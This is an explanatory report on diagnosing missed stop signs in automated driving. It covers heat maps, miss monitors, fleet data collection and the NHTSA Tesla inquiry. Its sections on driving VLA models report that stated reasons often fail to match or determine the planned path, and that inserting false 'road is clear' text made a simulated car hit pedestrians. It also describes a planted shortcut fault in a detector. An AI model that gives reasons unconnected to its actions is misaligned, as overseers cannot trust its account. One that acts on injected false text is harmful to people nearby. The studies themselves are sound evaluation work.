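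Whichever target they choose, engineers have to lower the detector's normal confidence threshold before making the maps. If the detector returns only boxes that score above 0.50, it will return nothing under most masks for a sign that originally scored 0.45, and the nearly blank map will wrongly suggest that the network found no evidence of a sign. Florez-Zela (2026) set the threshold at 0.001 in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* to keep weak detections in the study.

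### Lidar points and several sensors

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) adapted masking to lidar. It divides the space around the car into 20-centimetre cubes. In each of 3,000 runs, it removes all the points in a random selection of cubes and runs the detector on the remaining points. A point's value is the average similarity over the runs in which it was present, as in the hand-worked example.

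A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away. If the method removed the same share of cubes at every distance, the detector might always find the near car and never find the distant one, and neither result would show which points mattered. The method therefore keeps a larger share of the distant cubes.

The maps showed that the detectors recognised pedestrians mainly by the outline of the head and shoulders. They also showed that the surroundings matter. Some objects were still detected after every point inside their box was removed, apparently because an object leaves a distinctive gap in the laser points on the ground. A detector could therefore miss a pedestrian because of something outside the pedestrian's box, for instance if something else disturbed that gap. *FFAM* (2024) describes a gradient-based alternative that also gives every lidar point a value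 for one chosen detection.

When a network merges camera and lidar data, engineers also want to know which sensor was at fault for a miss. Park, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* that such a network mixes the sensors' information together. Their method separates it again, layer by layer, and attributes each prediction to the individual sensors.

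Shares such as "the camera contributed 77% and the lidar 23%" are hard to interpret, because an input with many features can dominate the total through sheer numbers. Suppose a sign covers 1,600 pixels with an average value of 0.0005 each, and 12 lidar points with an average value of 0.02 each. The pixels add up to 0.80 and the points to 0.24, which gives the camera 77% of the total, even though each lidar point matters 40 times as much as each pixel on average. For this reason, *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which studied networks that answer questions about videos, reports both each input's share of the total and its contribution per feature.

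Removing data also affects the two sensors differently. Missing points are normal in lidar data, because many laser pulses never return, but a black square in the middle of a photograph is unusual. The network may react to the square itself, so part of the camera's share may reflect that reaction rather than the loss of the image data underneath.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, avoid dividing credit by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recording which of them found each of 187,544 objects. Both found 38%, only the camera detector found 9%, only the lidar detector found 22%, and neither found 31%. The share found only by the camera detector varied greatly with the type of object, from 17% for traffic cones to 3% for trucks.

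An investigator can use the same approach on a single miss. If a lidar-only detector finds the pedestrian in the recording but the car's merged network does not, the lidar data probably contained enough information and the merged network failed to use it. This evidence is indirect because the lidar-only detector is a different network, trained separately.

### Randomising the weights

People can find a heat map convincing even when it is wrong about the network, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls confirmation bias. An engineer who suspects a shadow caused the miss will be convinced by a map that highlights the shadow, whether or not the network reacted to it. Researchers have therefore looked for tests of a map's faithfulness to the network that don't depend on anyone's impression.

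Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for heat maps in 2018. As *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes it, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the map again. This erases what the network learned about stop signs, so if the map still looks the same, the original can't have reflected that learning. Guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method at the time, failed this test. Petsiuk and colleagues reported that D-RISE passed, because its maps became unintelligible.

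Recent results are less clear-cut because they depend on how the tester measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a network for medical images that produces its own built-in map. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a failure, but the most highlighted tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. RISE's maps also had almost perfect cosine similarity, although their most highlighted patches had changed. Overlap is the more useful measure here because an engineer looks mainly at the most highlighted parts of a map.

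Some methods do worse. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from a method called SplitLRP ranked the parts of the image almost exactly as before. Some similarity was to be expected, because the earlier layers, which respond to edges and textures, were still intact. But a map that hardly changes can't explain what the last layers contributed in turning those edges and textures into a label.

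*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can depend on the network's weights and still be uninformative.

### Deleting what the map marks

A deletion test checks whether the regions marked on a heat map matter to the detector. The tester removes pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the detector's score. If the map is faithful, the score drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test adds the most important pixels to an empty image instead. When Petsiuk and colleagues compared methods on YOLOv3, D-RISE had a deletion area of 0.044, hardly better than the 0.046 of plain gradients, while Grad-CAM had 0.076. D-RISE had a clearer lead on insertion.

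Florez-Zela's October 2026 study found a serious problem with such comparisons. It applied D-RISE to 600 pedestrians that the same network had detected in PIE and JAAD, two collections of dashcam-style video. Weak detections appeared to have more faithful maps than strong ones. In PIE, the average deletion area (lower is more faithful) was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians detected with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third detected with the highest.

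Most of this follows from how the test is calculated. A detection score that starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero averages 0.4, while one that starts at 0.2 and never falls averages 0.2. The second map gets the better, lower result even though it is useless. In the study, the deletion area had a correlation of 0.76 with the strength of the detection before any pixels were removed.

Florez-Zela accepts deletion tests but recommends comparing only detections of similar strength. With that correction, maps for PIE were still less faithful than maps for JAAD over the middle range of scores. A company that has checked its heat maps on one city's streets therefore can't assume they are equally reliable in another. The study is too small to show why the collections differ. It also gives the maximum area deleted as 50% in one place and 30% in another, which makes its figures hard to compare with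 those of other studies.

The larger limitation is that this test can't check the maps that an investigator of a missed pedestrian most needs to trust. Florez-Zela started with 12,000 pedestrians, and the network failed to produce a well-placed box for 2,867 of them, or 24%, even with the threshold at 0.001. The study had to leave all of these out because they had no score that deletion could reduce.

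The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast scans. The table shows some of their deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Source of the map | Deleted parts painted black | Deleted parts excluded from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 |
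| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When the deleted parts of the image were painted black, Grad-CAM looked barely better than random and HiResCAM slightly worse. The paint damaged the network's answer so much that the order of deletion hardly mattered. When the researchers made the network ignore the deleted parts instead, both methods clearly beat a random order. This supports a common defence of heat maps, that some bad results are due to a flawed test. However, the evidence comes from one medical network with 57% accuracy, and making a network ignore deleted parts this cleanly requires a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as separate patches.

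*Smaller is Better* (2025) found that gradient maps of traffic-sign classifiers were consistently less faithful for ordinarily trained networks than for pruned ones, which have had some of their connections removed. Less faithful maps can still be useful, so the paper goes too far in concluding that nobody can rely on after-the-fact explanations of ordinary networks. Pruning a network after an incident can't help, because the map would then explain a different network from the one in the car. Choosing a larger network doesn't reliably improve explanations either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

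### Planting a known fault

The most direct test is to give a network a fault on purpose and see whether the maps show it. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in their training images. A detector trained on these images learned to rely on the dot. On images without dots, its average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other objects were unaffected.

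The researchers then moved the dot. In one image the detector reported a hydrant where there was none, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot. This is better evidence than a deletion score because the researchers knew what the map should highlight. But they showed a few examples and did not count how often the maps highlighted the dot.

The example also shows a weakness of heat maps in explaining misses. If this detector misses a stop sign that has no dot, it does so because the dot is absent. A heat map can only mark things that are in the image, so it might faintly highlight the red octagon without showing that the network was relying on something else. To find such a fault, the engineer also has to look at the heat maps of objects the network did detect. When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps of many detected hydrants, a bright spot appeared in the corner where the dot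 had been.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) look for the cause in the training data instead, by linking a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. In their experiments, this method exposed networks that relied on a planted patch, which conventional heat maps had failed to do. That result conflicts with D-RISE's success on the dots, perhaps because the networks, patches or heat-map methods differed. The link to training images also points investigators to a possible repair, because engineers can change those images and retrain the network.

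### Whether maps help people debug

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone find a fault. Petsiuk and colleagues tested their maps on people, but only asked them which map they preferred, which is easier than finding a fault. They chose 242 objects that a strong and a weak detector had both identified correctly, and showed 32 online workers both detectors' heat maps for each object. The workers preferred the strong detector's map in 50% of responses and the weak detector's in 27%.

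This suggests that the maps contain some information about a detector's quality. It doesn't show that they help an engineer explain a miss, because every object in the study had been detected and nobody had to find a fault. A better test would give two groups of engineers the same detector with a planted fault, and heat maps to only one group. The researchers could compare how many in each group found the fault, how long they took and how many confidently named the wrong cause. Confident mistakes matter because a persuasive but wrong map could leave an engineer worse off than no map.

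Defenders of heat maps can reasonably answer that a map is meant only to suggest a hypothesis. If a map highlights a shadow, the engineer can remove the shadow from the image and run the detector again. Even a method that is often wrong can save time if someone does this check.

### Monitors that warn of a miss without explaining it

Some researchers try to predict misses from the network's internal activity instead of explaining each one. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) noticed in *Did You Miss the Sign?* that when their detector missed a traffic sign, its feature maps often still had high activations at the sign's location. They trained a second network to distinguish these activations from those in other active regions. On Belgian roads, the second network found 80% of the missed signs, and 90% of its alarms were correct. In simulated fog, 77% of its alarms were correct.

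Lowering the detector's threshold isn't enough to make up for rain or fog. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of signs in clear images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To miss only 25% in rain or fog, it would have had to accept every candidate box.

Two monitors from 2026 are designed to detect missed road users rather than missed signs. One of them, *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), summarises the activations in four layers of a camera detector and trains a small network to predict whether the detector has missed anything in the image. Keser and Knoll evaluate it by AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random image with a miss above a random image without one, where guessing gives 0.5. LFA reached 0.91 and 0.84 for two detectors on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, and 0.80 and 0.72 on the larger and more varied BDD100K.

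These were the best results among the monitors compared, but a monitor can rank well and still fail to raise an alarm when it should. For one detector on KITTI, LFA at its chosen alarm setting failed to flag 21% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, while a simpler monitor that used only the last layer failed to flag 6%.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a lidar detector using four successive scans, covering a second and a half, because an object often disappears gradually as something moves in front of it. This raised the AUROC from 0.686 with a single scan to 0.704. Using the detector's own confidence as a warning gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that score highly.

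With an AUROC of 0.704, TRIM raises a lot of false alarms. The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test scans. To catch 95% of those, TRIM also has to raise an alarm on 76% of the other 5,101. That makes about 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones, so only 18% are correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every scan.

Neither monitor can explain a miss. LFA's internal weights show which layers were most useful for predicting errors, but not what in the street caused them. The most useful layers differed between the two collections. TRIM doesn't identify the missed object, and it counts an object as missed if the detector put it more than 3 metres from its true position. Rahman and colleagues' older monitor at least shows where in the image to look.

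Such warnings could still help investigators if the car saved its sensor data whenever the monitor raised an alarm, not only after a crash. With TRIM set to catch half of the scans with misses, the car would also save about 24% of the scans without misses. That would take a lot of storage, but much less than saving every scan.

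## When one network does everything: end-to-end driving and reasons given in words

Heat maps and monitors can help to explain a detector because engineers know it should have produced a box around the sign. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a path for the car and may never produce such a box, so engineers investigating a missed sign have the images, the path and billions of numbers in between. Some newer models also output explanations in words, which would make the investigation much easier if those explanations were reliable.

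### Learning to drive from recorded trips

Engineers usually train an end-to-end model by imitation, adjusting the network's weights on recordings of human driving until the path it outputs resembles the driver's. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model outputs 64 future positions spaced a tenth of a second apart, which cover about six seconds of driving.

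The part of the model that generates the path learns by removing noise, using formulas set out in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). Training mixes the human driver's recorded action a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z and must predict a − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the driver's action. Suppose the driver braked at 3 metres per second squared, so a = −3, with ε = 1 and t = 0.25. Then z = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, and the correct prediction is −4. If the network predicts −1, training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. On the road, the network starts from pure noise and applies its predictions in small steps until it arrives at an action.

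The driver might have braked for a stop sign, for a car already waiting there, or for both, and the training error doesn't distinguish between these cases. If most of the recorded stops happened behind another car, the network could learn to stop for brake lights and give signs little weight, and still have a low training error.

The stage-by-stage search described earlier doesn't work on an end-to-end model, which has no list of objects to compare with the street and no lane assignment to correct. Engineers can still change the input. If they replace a faded sign in the recording with a clean one and the car stops, the sign's appearance mattered. But they won't know whether the network failed to recognise the faded sign, or recognised it and gave it too little weight.

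### Why a sign on the screen proves little

One partial substitute is to give the network extra outputs, such as boxes around signs and other cars, which the car can show on its screen. The part of the network that produces these outputs and the part that generates the path usually share early layers, but they may use different information from those layers.

In an invented example, the shared layers calculate two numbers between 0 and 1: s, the evidence for a stop sign, and b, the evidence for brake lights ahead. The screen shows a sign whenever s is above 0.5. The driving part sets the car's speed at the stop line, in metres per second, to 13 − 12b − s. When the car follows another car to the line, both numbers are 1 and it stops. When it arrives alone, s is 1 and b is 0, so it crosses the line at 12 metres per second while the screen shows a stop sign. If engineers erase the sign from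 the images, the speed rises only to 13, so the sign had only a small effect on the driving.

The Key Largo recording raised a similar problem, because the program that drew a box around the parked Tahoe may not have been connected to the brakes. In an end-to-end model the connection exists, but the display doesn't show how strong it is.

Tesla's newest display may be even harder to interpret. In November 2026 the company began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most capable driver-assistance system. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a generated view of the car and its surroundings that replaces "all of the explicit model signals". Tesla says this view shows the driver what the car is planning to do. But a network that generates realistic video can add a plausible sign or leave out a real one, so an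 investigator shouldn't treat the picture as a list of detections. The notes don't make clear whether Tesla still records such a list.

Engineers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small program trained to read one fact, such as whether a stop sign is ahead, from the activations in a single layer. The monitor for missed traffic signs described in the previous section works similarly. Comparing probes from different layers gives engineers a rough version of the search through stages. If probes detect the sign in the early layers but not in the later ones, the network probably lost the information in between.

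Probes can mislead in two ways. Most stop signs stand at junctions, so a probe that seems to detect signs may be detecting junctions instead. Engineers need to test it on junctions without signs. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. In the invented example, a probe could detect s perfectly although the car hardly slows for it. To check whether the network uses the information, engineers can alter the activations until the probe no longer finds a sign, then see whether the path changes.

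### Models that give reasons in words

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines a language model that can process images with a part that generates the driving path. The Alpamayo models produce one sentence linking a decision to its cause, for example that the car should move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane. NVIDIA calls this a chain of causation. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, reports that Waymo's research model EMMA produces a four-part rationale before it generates a path.

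*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes the model's standing instruction to give its reasoning first and then the trajectory. The reasoning need not determine the trajectory, though. While generating the trajectory, the model has access to the language model's internal data on the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt, as well as on the sentence it has just produced. Information about a pedestrian can therefore affect the trajectory even if the written reasoning doesn't mention the pedestrian.

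To teach a model to give reasons, engineers need recorded drives labelled with reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections for vague advice to be cautious and for irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some labellers had also seen the whole video, so they explained decisions by events that happened afterwards. NVIDIA combined automatic labelling with human review to link each decision to evidence visible beforehand. But even a careful label is a later interpretation of someone else's driving, and the driver may have had a different reason.

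The model first learns to reproduce these labels word by word. NVIDIA then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own reasons and paths and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A large language model scores the reasoning, and another score rewards agreement between reason and action. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement by 37%. The 45% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a large language model also did the final grading, so the test resembles what the training rewarded. Nguyen and colleagues note that NVIDIA has not published how it measures agreement.

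*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes a different source of labels. A rule-based planner drives, and the training text comes from its internal record of active constraints, safety checks and rejected options. These reasons are true of the planner by construction, but they may not be true of the network that learns from them, because it could learn to reproduce the planner's text and paths separately.

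### Measuring agreement between words and driving

Nguyen and colleagues compare the speed change called for in the text with the one the model plans. Phrases such as "maintain speed" are ambiguous, so the researchers allow more than one interpretation of both the text and the plan, and count agreement if any of them match. Suppose a car moving at 3 metres per second plans to reach 3.2 a moment later. This 7% rise counts as either holding speed or accelerating. It conflicts with "slow down" but agrees with "maintain speed", which the researchers take to mean returning to normal speed when the car is moving this slowly. They average the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light doesn't dominate the score.

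They tested three models in the CARLA simulator: ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. The table shows the results for stop signs.

| | Distance to sign | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions the sign | over 20 m | 17% | 62% | 57% |
| | 10–20 m | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| | under 10 m | 61% | 96% | 79% |
| Text agrees with planned speed | over 20 m | 91% | 80% | 91% |
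| | 10–20 m | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| | under 10 m | 76% | 59% | 95% |

At more than 20 metres from the sign, ORION's text agreed with its driving 91% of the time but mentioned the sign only 17% of the time. This agreement doesn't help explain a miss, because the text and the driving would also agree if a car ran a stop sign and its text was "keep going because the road is clear".

A mismatch between a model's driving and its text can also be harmless. Within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, the two Alpamayo models' driving matched their text less than half the time. The researchers found that the cars had often already slowed to a crawl while the text still said to slow down.

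### Answers without a picture

A model can also give a sensible reason without using the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models for this. Its 20,498 questions about 19,200 video frames cover what is in the scene, what will happen next, what the car should do and why. The researchers repeated the questions under 17 conditions, including clean images, degraded images and no image.

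*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that models often gave plausible answers even without a usable image. The questions were part of the reason. In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" was the right answer about 78.6% of the time, so a model that always chose it would score about 78.6% without any camera images.

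DriveBench tests answers rather than driving, but driving models can take similar shortcuts. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Song and colleagues, whose models could still plan well without images or generated reasoning. The models planned worse when the researchers removed the text that accompanied the images.

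*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene were affecting the car. At a green light, for example, the light matters now, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter if she stepped out, and a parked car on the far side doesn't matter. The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, but this may understate its knowledge because the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

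Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the size of the error in the predicted path (−0.1). This is too little evidence for Chembu and colleagues' conclusion that language and driving are decoupled, because with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even a correlation known to be zero would not show whether any one model's path depends on its stated reason, because the correlation only compares different models.

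### Changing the words

The more direct test is to change the stated reason, keep everything else the same and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with four models. They deleted the text, changed the decision it stated (for example, from moving left to moving right), or inserted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect.

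The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres. The last column gives the shift when the researchers blanked out the camera images. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes than the others.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
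| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did, so these models seem to need some text but depend little on its meaning. In contrast, rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path by 0.64 metres on average, and by about 2 metres at the end. Deleting the sentence had no more effect than a harmless paraphrase, so the model usually drives almost the same path without it.

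Nguyen and colleagues also tested ORION. They took a text that had preceded braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This reduced the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense reduced the distance by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text influences its driving, but not through its meaning, so an investigator can't use it as an explanation.

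In the same study, the meaning of the text had a strong effect on Alpamayo-1.5. When the simulated car was on an empty road and the researchers inserted a sentence about a car ahead, it travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. They then put obstacles in the road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane.

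Chembu and colleagues, by contrast, found that swapping the reason did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but they tested only one scene. The Uber results probably overstate the effect, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. NVIDIA trained the model on real streets, so simulated images may give it weaker visual evidence to weigh against the words. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings, so their moderate effect is the best available estimate.

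Both studies also found that text affected Alpamayo-R1 less consistently or less strongly than Alpamayo-1.5. The downloadable version of R1 they tested lacks the reinforcement learning stage, so reinforcement learning probably ties the words more closely to the driving.

Tying a car's path more closely to its text doesn't always make it safer. The car will then also follow mistaken text, as the pedestrian trials show. Without that tie, mistakes in the text don't affect the driving, but the text can't explain it either. If the cameras clearly show a child, the car should brake whatever the text says, so a low score on these tests isn't necessarily a fault in the driving.

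### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object named in a model's reason, along with shadows and reflections that might reveal it. They made between 104 and 164 such edits for each of three models, then had the models produce new text and paths. The new text never described the removed object as still present. This is a good result because it shows that the reasons depend on the images.

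The paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written reason for moving right was originally a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, its text instead described moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

They did count how often unedited paths ended on the side the text named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one collection of scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

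This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. Many of its sentences describe small movements within a lane, which a gentle bend can hide. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 900 metres, the road shifts 2 metres to the left over 60 metres, so a car that moves half a metre to the right within its lane still ends up 1.5 metres to the left. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions as input. An instruction to turn left could produce both the words and the turn, which would then agree even if neither depended on the other.

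Investigators could apply the same tests to a single missed stop sign. Suppose the model generated text giving a clear road as the reason to keep going. The investigators replace that text with a sentence about stopping for the sign and rerun the model. If the car stops, they should look into why the original text left out the sign. If it drives on, correcting the text alone would not have prevented the violation. They should then erase the sign from the images. If neither the text nor the path changes, the sign probably had no influence on the drive.

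### Rare scenes and checkable outputs

The main argument for end-to-end models is that hand-designed connections between programs lose information. The Qualcomm lane rule dismissed relevant signs, for example, and the Uber software discarded a pedestrian's history. A single network can learn what to pass from one layer to the next, and engineers can train the whole network to drive better.

Adding reasons in words may help most in rare situations, for which there are few recordings to imitate. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are NVIDIA's own results, and they compare two end-to-end models, so they don't show that either is better than a system with separate stages. They also don't show that the reasons are faithful,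 because practice in producing explanations could improve the network's driving even if a particular sentence has no effect on the path.

Tesla claims a much larger gain for version 15, a 25-fold improvement in how often drivers have to make critical interventions. The release notes give no data or method for that figure.

The reason to keep checkable outputs is that people can compare them with the street, before and after an accident. Waymo's large networks still produce an explicit list of objects. If one of its cars runs a stop sign, engineers can at least check whether the sign was on that list. But someone has to decide in advance what belongs on the list, and an unusual hazard may not fit.

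For stop signs and traffic lights, that drawback seems small. They are standardised, the law specifies the response, and a separate check could make the car brake for a detected sign even if the main network did not respond to it. Most of the benefit of a single network comes in situations that nobody thought to describe. Waymo's approach of combining the two therefore looks better than relying on displays or sentences that may have little connection to the car's path.

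### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) shows what a regulator can ask about such a system. It lists 58 incidents known when the investigation of Teslas running FSD opened that October, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The two main types were running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. Some complaints alleged that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for a traffic light.

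In some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. This makes it less likely that the network missed the light, although the car could have stopped for something else. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

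By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to cover how the system classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, and whether they conflicted with the map. Tesla also had to list what the car showed the driver, what it planned to do and whether it indicated that plan. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between the display and the planned driving, and about the mechanism of each failure.

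These questions rightly treat detection, display and planning separately. Suppose the record shows that the car displayed a red light correctly but planned a path straight through it. The display rules out the simplest explanation, that no part of the network recognised the light, but it doesn't show why the network planned to drive through it. To find that out, Tesla would have to rerun the recording with the light changed to green or removed. The letter asks for all tests and simulations that Tesla has done or planned, but doesn't specify this one.

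Tesla took months to assemble its answers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) says that in January the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand and expected to process about ten incidents a week after that. In February, NHTSA gave Tesla more time to convert vehicle data and video into readable files. In March, it agreed that Tesla could submit a written narrative for incidents without the agreed data, and set a final deadline of 17 April for the crash answers. A narrative can describe what the car did, but nobody can test its explanation of why without recordings.

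A separate investigation into FSD in glare, fog and dust is further along. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that in each crash it reviewed, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency could hardly have found this without some record of what the software had detected, so Tesla has a practical reason to keep recording detections regardless of what the screen displays.

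Crashes at stop signs have continued. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but that doesn't show whether the car detected the sign.

The traffic-violation investigation was still open in spring 2026, when Tesla's last answers about crashes were due to NHTSA. *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (Infobae, October 2026), published a year after the investigation opened, mentions it but reports no outcome.

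## Repairing the fault and testing the explanation

Engineers can test their explanation of a missed stop sign by basing a repair on it. If a tree's shadow lowered the detector's confidence score for the sign, the car should miss other signs in patchy shade, and retraining the detector on such signs should reduce those misses. If the misses continue, the explanation was wrong or covered only some of them. Engineers therefore look for more cases like the first before changing anything.

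### Searching the fleet for similar signs

A company with many cars on the road can use them to collect the examples. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla did this, based on a February 2020 talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work. Tesla's cars had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves, and one symptom was that the boxes around these signs flickered. A real sign doesn't vanish and come back, so engineers can find these errors without labelling any images.

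Tesla's engineers trained a network to recognise partly hidden stop signs, using images they already had. They sent this network to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images, received tens of thousands of examples, and used them to improve the detector. The article doesn't report the miss rate before or after the change, so it shows how to collect examples but not how much the repair helped.

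Such a search can return mostly useless images, because the signs it targets are rare. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day, 2,000 of them largely hidden by leaves. If the search network recognises 60% of those and wrongly picks out 1% of the rest, the cars send back 1,200 useful images and 9,980 useless ones. People must then check about nine images for each one they can use.

A search network also tends to find signs like the ones in its training images, so it may overlook signs hidden by snow or a lamp post. Engineers can reduce this bias by collecting images with rules that don't depend on what the sign looks like. Cars can save images whenever the map contains a sign that the detector didn't report, or whenever a human driver stops at a junction where the software wouldn't have.

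Some of the new training images should show leaves but no sign. If the detector is trained mostly on leaves with a stop sign behind them, it may start to report stop signs in ordinary hedges.

### Grouping errors by what they have in common

Engineers need an idea of what to look for before they search a fleet. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sorts all of a detector's known errors into groups. For each error, the tool cuts out a close-up of the object and a wider view of its surroundings. In one false detection, the close-up showed three barrels, and only the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

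A vision network converts both cut-outs into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. The tool compresses the embeddings to ten numbers each and looks for dense clusters, leaving out errors that resemble no others. It then adds to each cluster the correctly detected objects whose embeddings lie close to it, to estimate how often the detector finds objects of that kind.

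Language models generate a written description of each group. One answers questions about the images, such as what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the view. Another generates up to ten rounds of follow-up questions and summarises the likely cause.

Six engineers who had worked on driver assistance or automated driving tried the tool on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs in everyday photographs. The car detector found 752 cars and missed 209. The tool sorted the detector's errors into 13 groups, including airport scenes, cars overlapping in the street, and cars at exhibitions with their bonnets open.

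One engineer used the tool to check whether snow caused errors. A search for snowy scenes returned eight missed cars and five false detections, and the tool estimated that the detector found only 27% of cars in snow, compared with 78% overall. The 27% is based on only 11 cars, and the comparison is unfair because the search covers only errors, and the tool adds only successes that look very similar. To measure the effect of snow, the engineer would need all the snowy images, including the ones in which the detector did well.

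Yan and colleagues also tried to repair the person detector. They took eight groups of its errors, picked similar images from the training data and trained the detector for one more round. They picked the images in two ways, by how closely they resembled the errors and by how well they matched the written descriptions.

| Images used for the extra round | Average precision afterwards |
|---|---|
| No extra round | 0.754 |
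| Original training images | 0.727 |
| Images that resembled the errors | 0.788 |
| Images that matched the descriptions | 0.785 |

Extra training on the original images made the detector worse, so the improvement came from the choice of images. The improvement may be smaller on new photographs, because the researchers measured it on the same images where they had found the errors.

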